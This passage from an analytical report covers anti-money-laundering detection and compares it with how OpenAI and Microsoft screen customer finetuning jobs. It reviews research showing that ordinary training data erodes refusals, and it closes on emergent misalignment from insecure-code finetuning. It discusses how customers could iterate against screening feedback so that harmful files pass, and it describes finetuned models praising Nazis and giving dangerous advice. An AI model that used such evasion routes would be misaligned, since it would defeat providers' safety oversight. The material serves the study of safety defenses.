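In simulations, the test detected smurfing every time when launderers had split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the smurfing in a dataset of 50,000 transactions but detected it in a dataset of 250,000 under two of three settings. The real data, from 2019, covered two types of transaction, with about 50,000 of one and 250,000 of the other. The bank keeps the types secret, and the paper calls them A and B. Neither showed evidence of smurfing. The highest estimate of ζ was 0.12 percentage points, for type B, and its lower limit was just below zero.

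The result for type A is weaker than it looks. With the wider of two ranges around the threshold, ζ was −3.2 points, so the curve missed the real distribution by a wide margin, in the opposite direction from the one smurfing would produce. Splitting 0.5% of transactions in the corresponding simulation raised ζ by only about 1.5 points, so the real data could have contained smurfing on that scale and ζ would still have been well below zero.

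The bank later stopped using the type A threshold, which gave Jensen and colleagues a second check. They compared payments in the month before the change with those in the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.26). But if type A continued at about 4,200 transactions a month, the test could only detect a gap of about three percentage points or more, which is far more smurfing than anyone would expect.

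The finding concerns one kind of adaptation at one bank. The thresholds may never have leaked, or launderers may have known them and stayed far below them or used other kinds of payment. A launderer who doesn't know a threshold can still guess that small payments are safer, which wouldn't produce a pile-up at any particular amount. The study therefore gives the bank some reassurance about leaks, but it can't show whether launderers adapt in general.

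### What one bank cannot see

Both methods so far use only the payments a bank can see, which are those involving its own customers. If the man with $36,000 banks at one institution and his mules at another, his bank sees four payments go out but can't follow them further. The mules' bank sees the money arrive and leave, but not the man's other accounts or the receiver's other income.

Deprez and colleagues measured the loss in HI-Small. The largest bank could see on average 7% of its clients' second-order networks, and the 50 largest banks together could see 42%. The largest bank's scores were not reliably better than guessing. Pooling the 50 banks' data gave an AUC of 0.67, the same as using the whole network. A large bank probably sees more in practice than these figures suggest, because the simulator created over 30,000 banks, half of which had no more than about four clients.

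*Project Aurora*, a 2023 study by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested pooling on a larger scale. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries. Fixed rules applied within single institutions found at most 25% of the launderers, while a graph neural network given payments from all six countries found about 80%. However, machine learning also found more than twice as many launderers as the rules when each institution worked alone, so much of the improvement came from machine learning rather than pooling.

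The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, carried out with the Bank of England and published in 2025, separated the two effects better because it used the same kind of machine learning throughout. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. About 1% of accounts took part in one of 2,000 laundering schemes, and each system flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which saw all the transfers but little about the customers, found 39%. When banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%.

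Pooling raised the detection rate by five percentage points, a modest gain given how much more the banks could see. The gain was larger for types of scheme absent from the training data, where the rate rose from 33% to 41%. The systems flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so their precision was roughly equal to their detection rate, and even with pooling about half the flagged accounts were innocent.

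Banks have legal and commercial reasons not to share their records, and American banks seldom report using their right to share information under section 314(b). *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a way to look for schemes across two institutions without combining their graphs. For each of its accounts, the first institution lists the payments to the second institution that can be traced back to that account. The second institution lists, for each of its own accounts, the incoming payments that eventually reach that account. If the man with $36,000 uses the first institution, and his mules and the receiver use the second, his list and the receiver's will contain the same four payments.

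The institutions compare short numerical fingerprints of their lists instead of exchanging the lists themselves. The fingerprints match with a probability equal to the lists' overlap, which is the number of payments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The first institution stores its fingerprints in a compact table, and the second checks its own fingerprints against that table.

Tian and colleagues ran this on real payments between Alipay, the Chinese mobile payment service, and E-Commerce Bank. After removing irrelevant records, they had about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. They drew 100 of the detected groups at random and checked whether the companies had already identified the accounts as illicit. In 59 groups, more than half the accounts were illicit. Another 39 had at least one illicit account, and two were not laundering groups.

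The 59 groups are good evidence that the method finds real laundering. The 39 are harder to interpret because a large group could include one illicit account by chance. The paper can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many schemes the method missed and the companies kept the total number of detected groups secret.

Privacy protections can also make sharing fail. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio and Fenoglio, 2026) divided HI-Small among up to 32 data holders. The biggest improvement came from payments that the banks at both ends had already recorded, which required no further exchange about individual accounts. When banks shared detailed account descriptions, the random noise added to protect customers made them useless for detection before it gave much privacy. Simple counts remained useful even under strong protection.

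### Why so much of the evidence is simulated

Spar Nord and the two Chinese companies supplied real payments, but all the detection rates above come from simulations, as do GARG-AML's results. Banks can rarely publish customers' transactions. The BIS team built its own dataset because it found no real one that covered many banks and marked the illicit accounts.

Reliable labels would be scarce even if banks published everything. A bank can label an account as illicit once an investigation confirms it, but an unlabeled account may belong to an honest customer or an undetected launderer. The Hertha report cites an estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that authorities recover less than 2% of illicit money. Banks also seldom hear what happens to the reports they file. A model trained on past cases will therefore tend to flag the kinds of laundering that investigators already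 recognize, and some of its apparent false positives may be launderers.

Detection works less well without labels, at least in simulation. In Project Hertha, models trained on labeled cases found 39% of the illicit accounts, while models that only flagged unusual accounts in the payment system's data found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts flagged as unusual were innocent, since most unusual behavior isn't criminal.

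A simulator provides perfect labels because its designers decide who the launderers are, but they also decide what laundering looks like. If they include scatter-gather schemes and someone tests a scatter-gather detector on them, a good result shows only that the detector can find smurfing as the designers imagine it. The BIS team based Project Hertha's schemes on published reports, earlier research and expert advice, and even the "new" schemes were new only in that the models had not been trained on them. Those sources are sensible, but experts know most about schemes that have already been discovered.

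Many studies also depend on the same simulator. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) used HI-Small too, split among three to 50 participants, and Tian and colleagues used IBM's simulator alongside their real data. Any unrealistic feature of the simulator could affect all these results in the same way. IBM's larger dataset, LI-Large, at least includes laundering that fits no neat pattern. About four-fifths of its laundering transactions fit none of the simulator's eight named shapes, and smurfing shapes account for less than 8%.

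*Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection* (2025) used a network of real payments from Rabobank, a Dutch bank. It searched for cycles, in which money returns to where it started, and gave the highest scores to cycles whose accounts were important to the flow of money but inconspicuous. Only a few cycles scored highly, few enough for a bank to investigate by hand. The data had no labels, so the researchers could not tell whether any of those accounts belonged to launderers.

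## How OpenAI and Microsoft have screened finetuning jobs

OpenAI and Microsoft both check the training data before finetuning and the finished model afterwards. A customer's data usually arrives in a single file, so the provider can examine all of it together.

### An OpenAI job from upload to release

A customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini finetuning job on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The customer created the job at 15:31. OpenAI's software validated the files within seven seconds and started training almost immediately. At 16:18 it finished the model and began to evaluate it against the company's usage policies. The evaluation ran into an internal error each time, and the job failed after the third attempt. Other customers reported the same problem, two of them with several completely different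 datasets.

OpenAI's guide to supervised finetuning doesn't describe a check of the training file, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from an error message, which one customer quoted in another forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, a file might be blocked because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it attempted to create outputs that violate them. The first reason sounds like a check in which a classifier judges every example and the job stops if too many fail. The second might refer to a judgment about the whole file, or it might describe the same check in different words.

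According to the guide, OpenAI tests the finished model's behavior in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks the company's policies. Some of the worst material, such as sexual content involving minors, has its own category. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many examples fail in any one category.

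OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a category has 100 test prompts and OpenAI blocks any model that answers more than five of them badly. A model that answers 20% of such prompts badly would almost certainly be blocked. One that answers 5% badly would be blocked about 38% of the time, so two tests of the same model would give different results nearly half the time.

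Having many categories also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each category, and the categories were independent, it would fail at least one of the 13 about 12% of the time. The real figure would be lower if models that fail one category tend to fail others too, but a provider still has to set each threshold more leniently than it would for a single test.

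### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft finetunes OpenAI's models on its own cloud and runs its own checks. AliciaFrame (2024) explained in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* that Microsoft runs them because customers were worried about accidentally removing a model's safeguards and because the company wanted to keep bad actors from adapting powerful models for harmful purposes.

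A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training. Before training, software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set level of severity, the job fails. After training, the software simulates conversations with the finetuned model and checks its replies for the same four kinds of content, using Microsoft's approach for testing the original models. If the rate of harmful replies is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.

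Microsoft has language models rate the replies, giving each model a definition of a particular risk. According to the current documentation, Microsoft still evaluates both the training data and the outputs of finetuned models, using thresholds that customers cannot change.

Neither company's data check is likely to stop a harmful job whose examples all look innocuous, unless OpenAI's check judges the file as a whole. Testing the finished model is more likely to catch one, but both companies test for fixed categories of harm. Microsoft's four categories leave out several of OpenAI's, such as illicit instructions and bad advice, so a model that had learned to recommend reckless investments in a polite tone could pass Microsoft's test. The economics answers with a consistent political lean, which shifted GPT-4.1's views on unrelated subjects, would probably produce a model that passed both companies'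 tests, because OpenAI's propaganda category covers only ideologies that violate its policies.

Microsoft also monitors how customers use a finetuned model after deployment. Filters check prompts and replies in real time, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. If it finds any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. Some customers are allowed to opt out of the human review. This monitoring can catch behavior that the earlier test missed, but only after the model has started giving harmful replies to users. It is also designed to find abuse of the service, so it may miss a customer whose model gives subtly bad advice.

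### What neither company publishes

OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish the detection rates, false positive rates or thresholds of their checks, the number of test prompts they use, or the number of jobs they block. By contrast, FinCEN counts the reports that banks file, although banks' figures are hard to interpret.

OpenAI opened finetuning of GPT-3.5 to customers in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. At that scale, its checks could block many harmless jobs. Suppose it received 200,000 jobs, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and its checks blocked 80% of the harmful jobs and 1% of the rest. It would block 160 harmful jobs and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 7% of the blocked jobs would be harmful. If the checks blocked only 0.1% of harmless jobs, that would be about 200 jobs, and 44% of the blocked jobs would be harmful.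 Outsiders can't tell whether either case is realistic.

Microsoft may have trouble working out its own error rates. Its service logs only whether a model was deployable and doesn't store training data with the evaluations. This protects customers' privacy, but if a model that passed later turns out to be harmful, nobody can look up how close it came to failing. Outside researchers have tested audits on models that had already passed providers' checks, which gives some idea of what kinds of harmful models get through but not how often they do.

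### Complaints about rejected jobs

Developers' complaints are the main public evidence about false alarms. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who studies how well language models classify political discourse reported that OpenAI had refused a training file for GPT-4o mini. The file contained crude language and political argument, and the same task had run on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the problematic posts, but that would have made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. The researcher then tried a public dataset of tweets from a 2018 research competition, and OpenAI blocked that too. Another developer had the same problem with election campaign emails.

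Microsoft's customers had similar trouble. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a classifier whose training data failed the check for violence, apparently because of 70 examples. The organization had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on models it deployed, but that approval did not affect the check on training data. It couldn't remove the examples because the classifier needed them. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported failing the same check with a file that included dialogue from films and television.

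The classifier jobs are probably false alarms. Training makes the replies in a file more probable, and in a classifier's file the replies are labels. Learning to label violent posts "violent" doesn't make a model violent, unless the training weakens its refusals as a side effect. A check could avoid many of these mistakes by judging each reply as a response to its prompt, instead of looking for alarming words anywhere in the example. It would still need the prompts, because "Yes, that will work" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

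Many developers had tried to remove harmful examples from their files first. OpenAI's support staff recommended using its public moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content. One developer used it to find and remove 17 harmful examples out of 900, but OpenAI still blocked the rest. Cohen also removed everything the tool flagged, but the file still failed Microsoft's check. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer asked whether OpenAI's check was stricter than the public tool, or whether it added up small risks across the file. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.

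The second possibility is more interesting because adding up risks would make the screening a dataset-level check. Some developers whose files failed got small parts of them through, which is consistent with adding up risks. It is also consistent with a limit on the number of bad examples, or with a few bad examples in the part they left out. Even a check that added up scores for hate and violence would miss a file whose examples shared some other trait, such as a tendency toward reckless advice.

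Other complaints concern inconsistency. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer reports running two jobs at the same time with the same data, except that one file labeled the instructions before each conversation "system" and the other labeled them "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same dataset, settings and random seed that had previously produced a passing model, but the new model failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to keep this from happening again.

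That last case is the best evidence of a false positive, since OpenAI apparently changed its system in response. For most of the others, we have only the developer's word that the data was harmless. We can't estimate a false positive rate from these cases, because people whose jobs go through have no reason to post about it.

### Telling customers why they failed

When a finetuned model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories missed their thresholds and suggests using this to decide what to retrain. Microsoft's sample messages also list the categories, whether the data or the model failed. An honest company whose customer-service bot fails on self-harm can then add examples of good replies on that subject, rather than guess what to fix.

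A dishonest customer learns from the same message which part of the test to work on. They can revise the file and resubmit it until the model passes, without making the model any safer on subjects the test doesn't cover. Honest customers could end up with such a model by accident if they fix only the category that failed. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, which is fair to customers whose data it wrongly rejects but also makes repeated attempts cheaper.

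A bank can keep a suspicious activity report secret because the deposit goes through as usual, but a finetuning provider can't hide a blocked job from a customer who is waiting for the model. The provider can only decide how much to explain. Naming the failed category probably reveals little, since the categories are already public. Revealing the test prompts would be riskier, because the customer could then train the model to answer exactly those prompts well.

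It is harder to decide whether to tell customers which lines are harmful. Developers complained that OpenAI didn't identify the offending lines, and one thought that it used to. A Microsoft error message that Ayala quoted in 2025 had a heading for the line numbers of some harmful examples. Line numbers would save honest customers a great deal of work, but they would also help someone turn an openly harmful file into one whose remaining examples all look innocuous.

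The forum threads suggest that repeated attempts to submit a rejected file would be a poor sign that a customer is dishonest. Researchers and ordinary developers also resubmitted their files many times, often by trial and error, because they had no other way to find the problem.

Asking customers what their data is for would probably work better. The political researcher had a good explanation and a public dataset to support it. A bank investigator would want that kind of evidence, but OpenAI's support first replied with generic advice. Another developer wrote to OpenAI's researcher access and safety teams and had heard nothing after a month. If a person reviewed such cases, the provider could tell customers with a credible explanation which lines had failed, and tell everyone else only the category.

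### OpenAI closes its service

These checks will soon matter less at OpenAI because the company is phasing out self-serve finetuning. Starting January 6, 2027, customers who still have access won't be able to create new jobs.

Many of their existing models will soon stop working, because finetuned models shut down with their base models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including finetuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who finetunes one of them just before the deadline may be able to use it for little more than a week, though OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

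OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its timetable. In the email to developers, as a customer quoted it in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI said it was "winding down" the service and gave the dates. Tessl, a software company, reported on its blog that OpenAI explained the decision in the email by pointing to its newest models, under a heading about frontier models reducing the need for finetuning. Developers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI wanted to free up scarce computing power. Nothing OpenAI has published about the closure suggests that safety played a part, though it may have.

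Microsoft intends to keep letting customers finetune OpenAI's models. In February 2026, it promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September and use the finetuned models until March 31, 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). For GPT-4.1, Microsoft planned to allow training until it retired the base model, and to run finetuned versions for another year. Microsoft will therefore probably still be checking some finetuned OpenAI models after OpenAI has stopped running its own checks.

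Microsoft's service also covers open-weight models, and in April 2026 it listed four, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The descriptions of its safety evaluation mostly concern OpenAI's closed models, and it isn't clear whether the open-weight ones go through the same tests.

### Tinker's rules and the limit set by open weights

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service lets customers run their own training loops. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated on July 15, applies to its model weights and any modified versions, whether people download them or use them through Tinker. It prohibits many uses, including weapons development, fraud, harassment and unlicensed medical advice. Users also may not try to disable or remove the models' built-in safety measures, and they are responsible for what others do with their products.

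The policy doesn't describe any screening of training data or finished models, though the company may well do some. A contract on its own works only if somebody notices a violation. The rule covers attempts to remove a model's safeguards, so it would be hard to apply to a customer who weakened them unintentionally. When somebody downloads the weights and trains them privately, the company will usually have no way to know how they were trained.

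Any provider that screens jobs on open-weight models faces the problem that a rejected customer can train the same model elsewhere. If Microsoft rejected a harmful job on Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the customer could download the model and train it on the same file. Someone who splits cash among several American banks still faces the same reporting rules at each one, but no such rule covers a customer's own hardware.

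The effect is easy to calculate. If a provider detects a share d of harmful jobs, and a share s of the customers it blocks get an equally harmful model elsewhere, then the share of harmful models it prevents is

d · (1 − s)

If a provider detects 80% of harmful finetuning jobs and the customers it blocks all give up, it prevents 80% of the harmful models. If three-quarters of those customers train their models elsewhere, it prevents only 20%. The provider mistakenly blocks the same number of harmless jobs in both cases, so in the second it prevents a quarter as many harmful models for each harmless job it blocks.

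For closed models, s should be lower because outsiders can't download them. But Stanford HAI pointed out that selling finetuning for a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one, and screening keeps the closed model's risks lower. The benefit of screening depends on how much better the closed model is than the open-weight alternatives. The closed models that customers could finetune were not the newest. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI now recommends that its users move to GPT-6 Luna. A determined person blocked from finetuning GPT-4.1 could probably do about as much harm with a good open-weight model.

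Customers who cause harm by accident have no reason to recreate the faulty model on their own machines. A company that learns its customer-service bot has stopped refusing dangerous requests, for example, will want to repair the bot. For these customers s is close to zero, even when the model is open-weight, so a check that finds accidental damage keeps nearly all of its value. Providers with limited resources should probably devote more of them to these customers than discussions of bad actors suggest.

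## Ordinary training data that weakens refusals

The best-known evidence that honest customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals comes from the experiments behind the Stanford HAI policy brief. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and ran the finetuning of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. For both models they used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about pictures.

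To measure refusals, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies rated 5, the most harmful, before and after finetuning for one pass through each dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
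| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test that covered only violence and hate would have understated the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so the same file can produce an acceptable model under some training settings and a harmful one under others.

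### Do newer models still show it?

Newer open-weight models do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark rose from 11% to 62%. With Dolly it reached 80.5%. Llama 3 8B went only from 13% to 24% on Alpaca, so two closely related models can react very differently to the same data. (Two rows of the paper's Dolly results for a third model, Qwen2.5, match rows for Llama 3 digit for digit, presumably by mistake, and are best ignored.)

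In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a more recent model, through training and found that it also lost refusals on both datasets. Its safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, so testing a half-trained model could badly mislead a provider. Narrower data can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that take audio.

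Customers may not notice that training has weakened a model's refusals, because the model can still do its job. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had refused nearly every harmful request answered up to 85.7% of such requests after training on 100 benign examples. In a comparable test, accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%.

All these newer results come from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly far fewer. They don't establish how much ordinary training data would weaken refusals in a closed model such as GPT-4.1.

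### Two ways to rank ordinary examples

Alpaca and Dolly contain thousands of examples, and some probably weaken refusals more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tried to identify the more harmful ones before training by comparing each example with a reference set of harmful requests and replies, and found that as few as ten references were enough.

Their first measure compares internal representations. As a model reads an example, each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers. He and colleagues took the list from the last layer at the last token of the reply, h(z) for a training example z and h(z′) for a harmful reference z′, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

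similarity = h(z)·h(z′) / (|h(z)| |h(z′)|)

A similarity of 1 means that the two lists point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The other measure compares gradients, the pushes that examples would give the weights. If the provider trains on z for one small step of size η, the loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

η · g(z)·g(z′)

where g is the gradient of the loss. A large positive value means that learning z also makes the reply in z′ more probable. He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of each reply, because a refusal usually shows itself at the start, and scaled the gradients to equal length so that short replies wouldn't dominate. They then averaged the gradients of the harmful references. They did the same for a safe set, which paired the identical requests with refusals. The score is

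score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

In one harmless example, the user asks for three ways to save water, and the reply is a numbered list. In another, the user asks what a scientist in a short biography studied, and the reply is one sentence. Two invented numbers per example are enough to show the calculation, although real representations and gradients contain thousands to billions of numbers.

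Suppose the harmful reference has the representation (3, 4), the water list has (4, 3) and the biography answer has (5, 0). The list's cosine similarity to the reference is 24/25, or 0.96, and the biography's is 15/25, or 0.6, so the list ranks higher.

Suppose g_harm is (0.6, 0.8) and g_safe is (−0.6, 0.8). Their second components are equal because both sets respond to the same requests. If the list's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), its score is 0.96 − 0 = 0.96. If the biography's gradient is (0, 1), its score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With the harmful set alone, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.8, and the two examples would look almost equally risky. Subtracting the safe set's term removes what harmful replies and refusals have in common.

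### How well the rankings predicted lost refusals

He and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples, 100 random ones and the 100 lowest-scoring ones. They then gave each copy 520 harmful requests. With the gradient score, GPT-3.5 gave the worst rating to these shares of the replies:

| Dataset | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
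| Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

The score is clearly informative, although the lowest-scoring Dolly examples did more damage than random ones. Representations were less reliable. They worked well on Alpaca but ranked GSM8K examples backwards, with 18.3% for the examples rated riskiest and 47.3% for those rated safest.

Lists and math problems ranked high. Random samples of each from Alpaca also did more harm than random samples of the whole dataset, at 39% for lists and 56% for math. Training on lists may weaken refusals because the model learns to open with the first item instead of an apology. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activations to rank the examples in Dolly, and found brainstorming and open-ended questions risky but classification and questions about a supplied text safe. Their finetuned model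 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to comply with both. Guo and colleagues similarly found that the internal signal for refusing survived training, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it.

Later tests of the rankings are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues sorted examples into five bands of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and trained a model on each. If a ranking is good, each safer band should do less damage than the one before it. The gradient score from He and colleagues met this standard in one of six combinations of model and dataset, and their representation measure met it in none. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, training on the band that the gradient score rated riskiest led to 3% harmful answers, while training on the band it rated safest led to 16%. Wang and colleagues' own score, which compares how each example would change the model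 with the changes that deliberately unsafe and safe training produce, passed in 10 of 12 tests. They had a reason to want the older methods to do worse, but unfavorable settings alone would not easily explain a reversal as large as the one with Dolly.

Guo and colleagues doubt that ranking examples identifies the main cause of weakened refusals. In their experiments, examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted least and random examples all weakened refusals to a similar degree. These results may be compatible with those that favor ranking. If almost any 100 examples are enough to break a fragile model's refusals, a ranking can't predict which examples will do more harm. Ranking can be more useful when the safety training is more robust or the finetuning is milder.

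### Using a ranking to screen jobs

A provider with many models may want to score a file once and use the result for all of them. Examples that He and colleagues had ranked with Llama-2-7b-Chat also weakened other models, but their advantage over random examples shrank from 54 percentage points on the original model to 17 on Llama 3 8B and 15 on Gemma 7B. Wang and colleagues' score transferred better. Rankings from Llama 3.1 8B predicted the order of damage in Qwen3-8B, and rankings from Qwen3-8B predicted it in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. *DataShield* (2026), a different method from Zhang and colleagues' despite the name, builds its reference directions from several models so that its scores can be used across models.

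Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues needed 3.5 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to rank 10,000 examples with He and colleagues' gradient method, and half an hour with their own. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a large public finetuning dataset, in about an hour on eight fast GPUs. They compressed the gradients, calculated them only for the last four blocks of the network, and used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a job with 10,000 examples would take about five minutes on one GPU and cost roughly 26 cents at $3 an hour.

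Turning a ranking of examples into a decision about a job is harder. Even a harmless file has a riskiest 20%. A provider could instead add up the gradient scores. Because each score is a dot product, the sum measures the file's combined push away from refusals, at least for the first training step and before any scaling of the gradients. This would check the dataset as a whole, but the provider would still need a threshold that means the same thing for a file of 50 poems and a file of 50,000 tax questions. Reddy and colleagues designed their score only to rank examples, not to estimate how much damage they would do.

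None of these ranking studies reports how many useful datasets such a threshold would flag. The number could be large, because lists, arithmetic and open-ended questions are common in training data for legitimate products such as math tutors.

A behavioral check measures lost refusals more directly, but a ranking also suggests which lines to change.

### When the customer is honest and the model is harmful

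Suppose a tutoring company uploads ordinary math problems and the resulting model starts helping people write malware. Flagging this job is correct because the model is harmful, even though the company's purpose was innocent. This differs from the bank's alert on the café owner, which was a false positive because her purpose was innocent.

If ordinary training data often weakens refusals by accident, a check can identify damaged models with high precision even when few customers are malicious. Suppose 300 of 1,000 jobs seriously weaken refusals, and a check flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 240 jobs that weaken refusals and 70 that don't, a precision of 77%. But if only five of the 1,000 customers meant any harm, at least 305 of the 310 flagged jobs come from honest customers. A flag is therefore good evidence that a model needs work but very weak evidence that the customer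 meant harm, and a provider that suspended accounts because of it would mostly be punishing honest customers.

### Repairing the job instead of blocking it

Blocking a finetuning job protects the public but denies an honest customer a finetuned model. The provider could instead remove the most damaging examples. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the riskiest 20% of their Alpaca sample, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32.5% of harmful requests after training, compared with 62% without filtering. Filtering with He and colleagues' gradient ranking gave a rate of 52%. Even 32.5% is about three times the original model's 11%.

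Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of Tulu 3, chosen by the examples' effect on the weights, and tested the trained models with harmful requests followed by text that software had optimized to defeat refusals. The attack's success rate on a small Qwen model fell from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that an AI judge rated least safe lowered it only to 47.3%, so the examples' effect on the weights was evidently a better guide than their content. The models trained on the filtered data mostly kept their abilities in math, coding and medicine.

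Tulu 3 covers many subjects, so it can lose a fifth of its examples with less harm than a specialized file can. He et al. found that finetuning on the lowest-scoring GSM8K examples gave 19.2% accuracy on math, about the same as the 21.0% from random examples. But the model had scored 18.4% without finetuning, and differences this small on 500 test questions could easily be chance. So it is still unclear whether filtering would make a math tutor worse.

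A provider can mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, without changing the customer's own data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, compared with 5.5% before finetuning. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more soon stopped helping. Guo and colleagues had more success, restoring refusals with a few safety examples, as one would expect if training had overridden the ability to refuse without erasing it. Making replies begin with a fixed, refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining, but a provider would probably not want a customer's chatbot to start its replies that way.

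The provider can also change how it trains. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats lost refusals as forgetting, and adapts methods that help a network keep old skills while it learns new ones. *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure behind refusals during training. In tests on GSM8K, it kept much more of the models' safety and still achieved competitive math scores. Guo and colleagues got some protection from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but the protection weakened as the dataset grew. Some loss of safety may be unavoidable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new capability. These limits depend partly on how similar the safety data is to the original.

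A sensible provider would train the model, test its refusals, try to repair them if they had weakened, and test again. It would block the job only if the repaired model still failed. It should also tell the customer what it changed, since a researcher comparing models needs to know that the training data differs slightly from what they uploaded. The provider can do all this without deciding whether the customer meant harm. The second test matters as much as the first because repairs that work on ordinary data may fail on a file designed to withstand them.

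## Harmless-looking datasets that change a model's character

A finetuned model can still refuse harmful requests and yet have a different character. It might answer an ordinary question with callous advice, or talk as if it were somebody else. Researchers have caused such changes to study them, and some of their datasets give a reviewer much less evidence of the change than others.

### Insecure code and its educational control

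In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. In each training example, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the reply included an unrequested security flaw without warning the user. The researchers called the result emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with the values that the developer trained the model to follow. The finetuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). It gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to *AIs behaving badly*, Scimex's summary for journalists.

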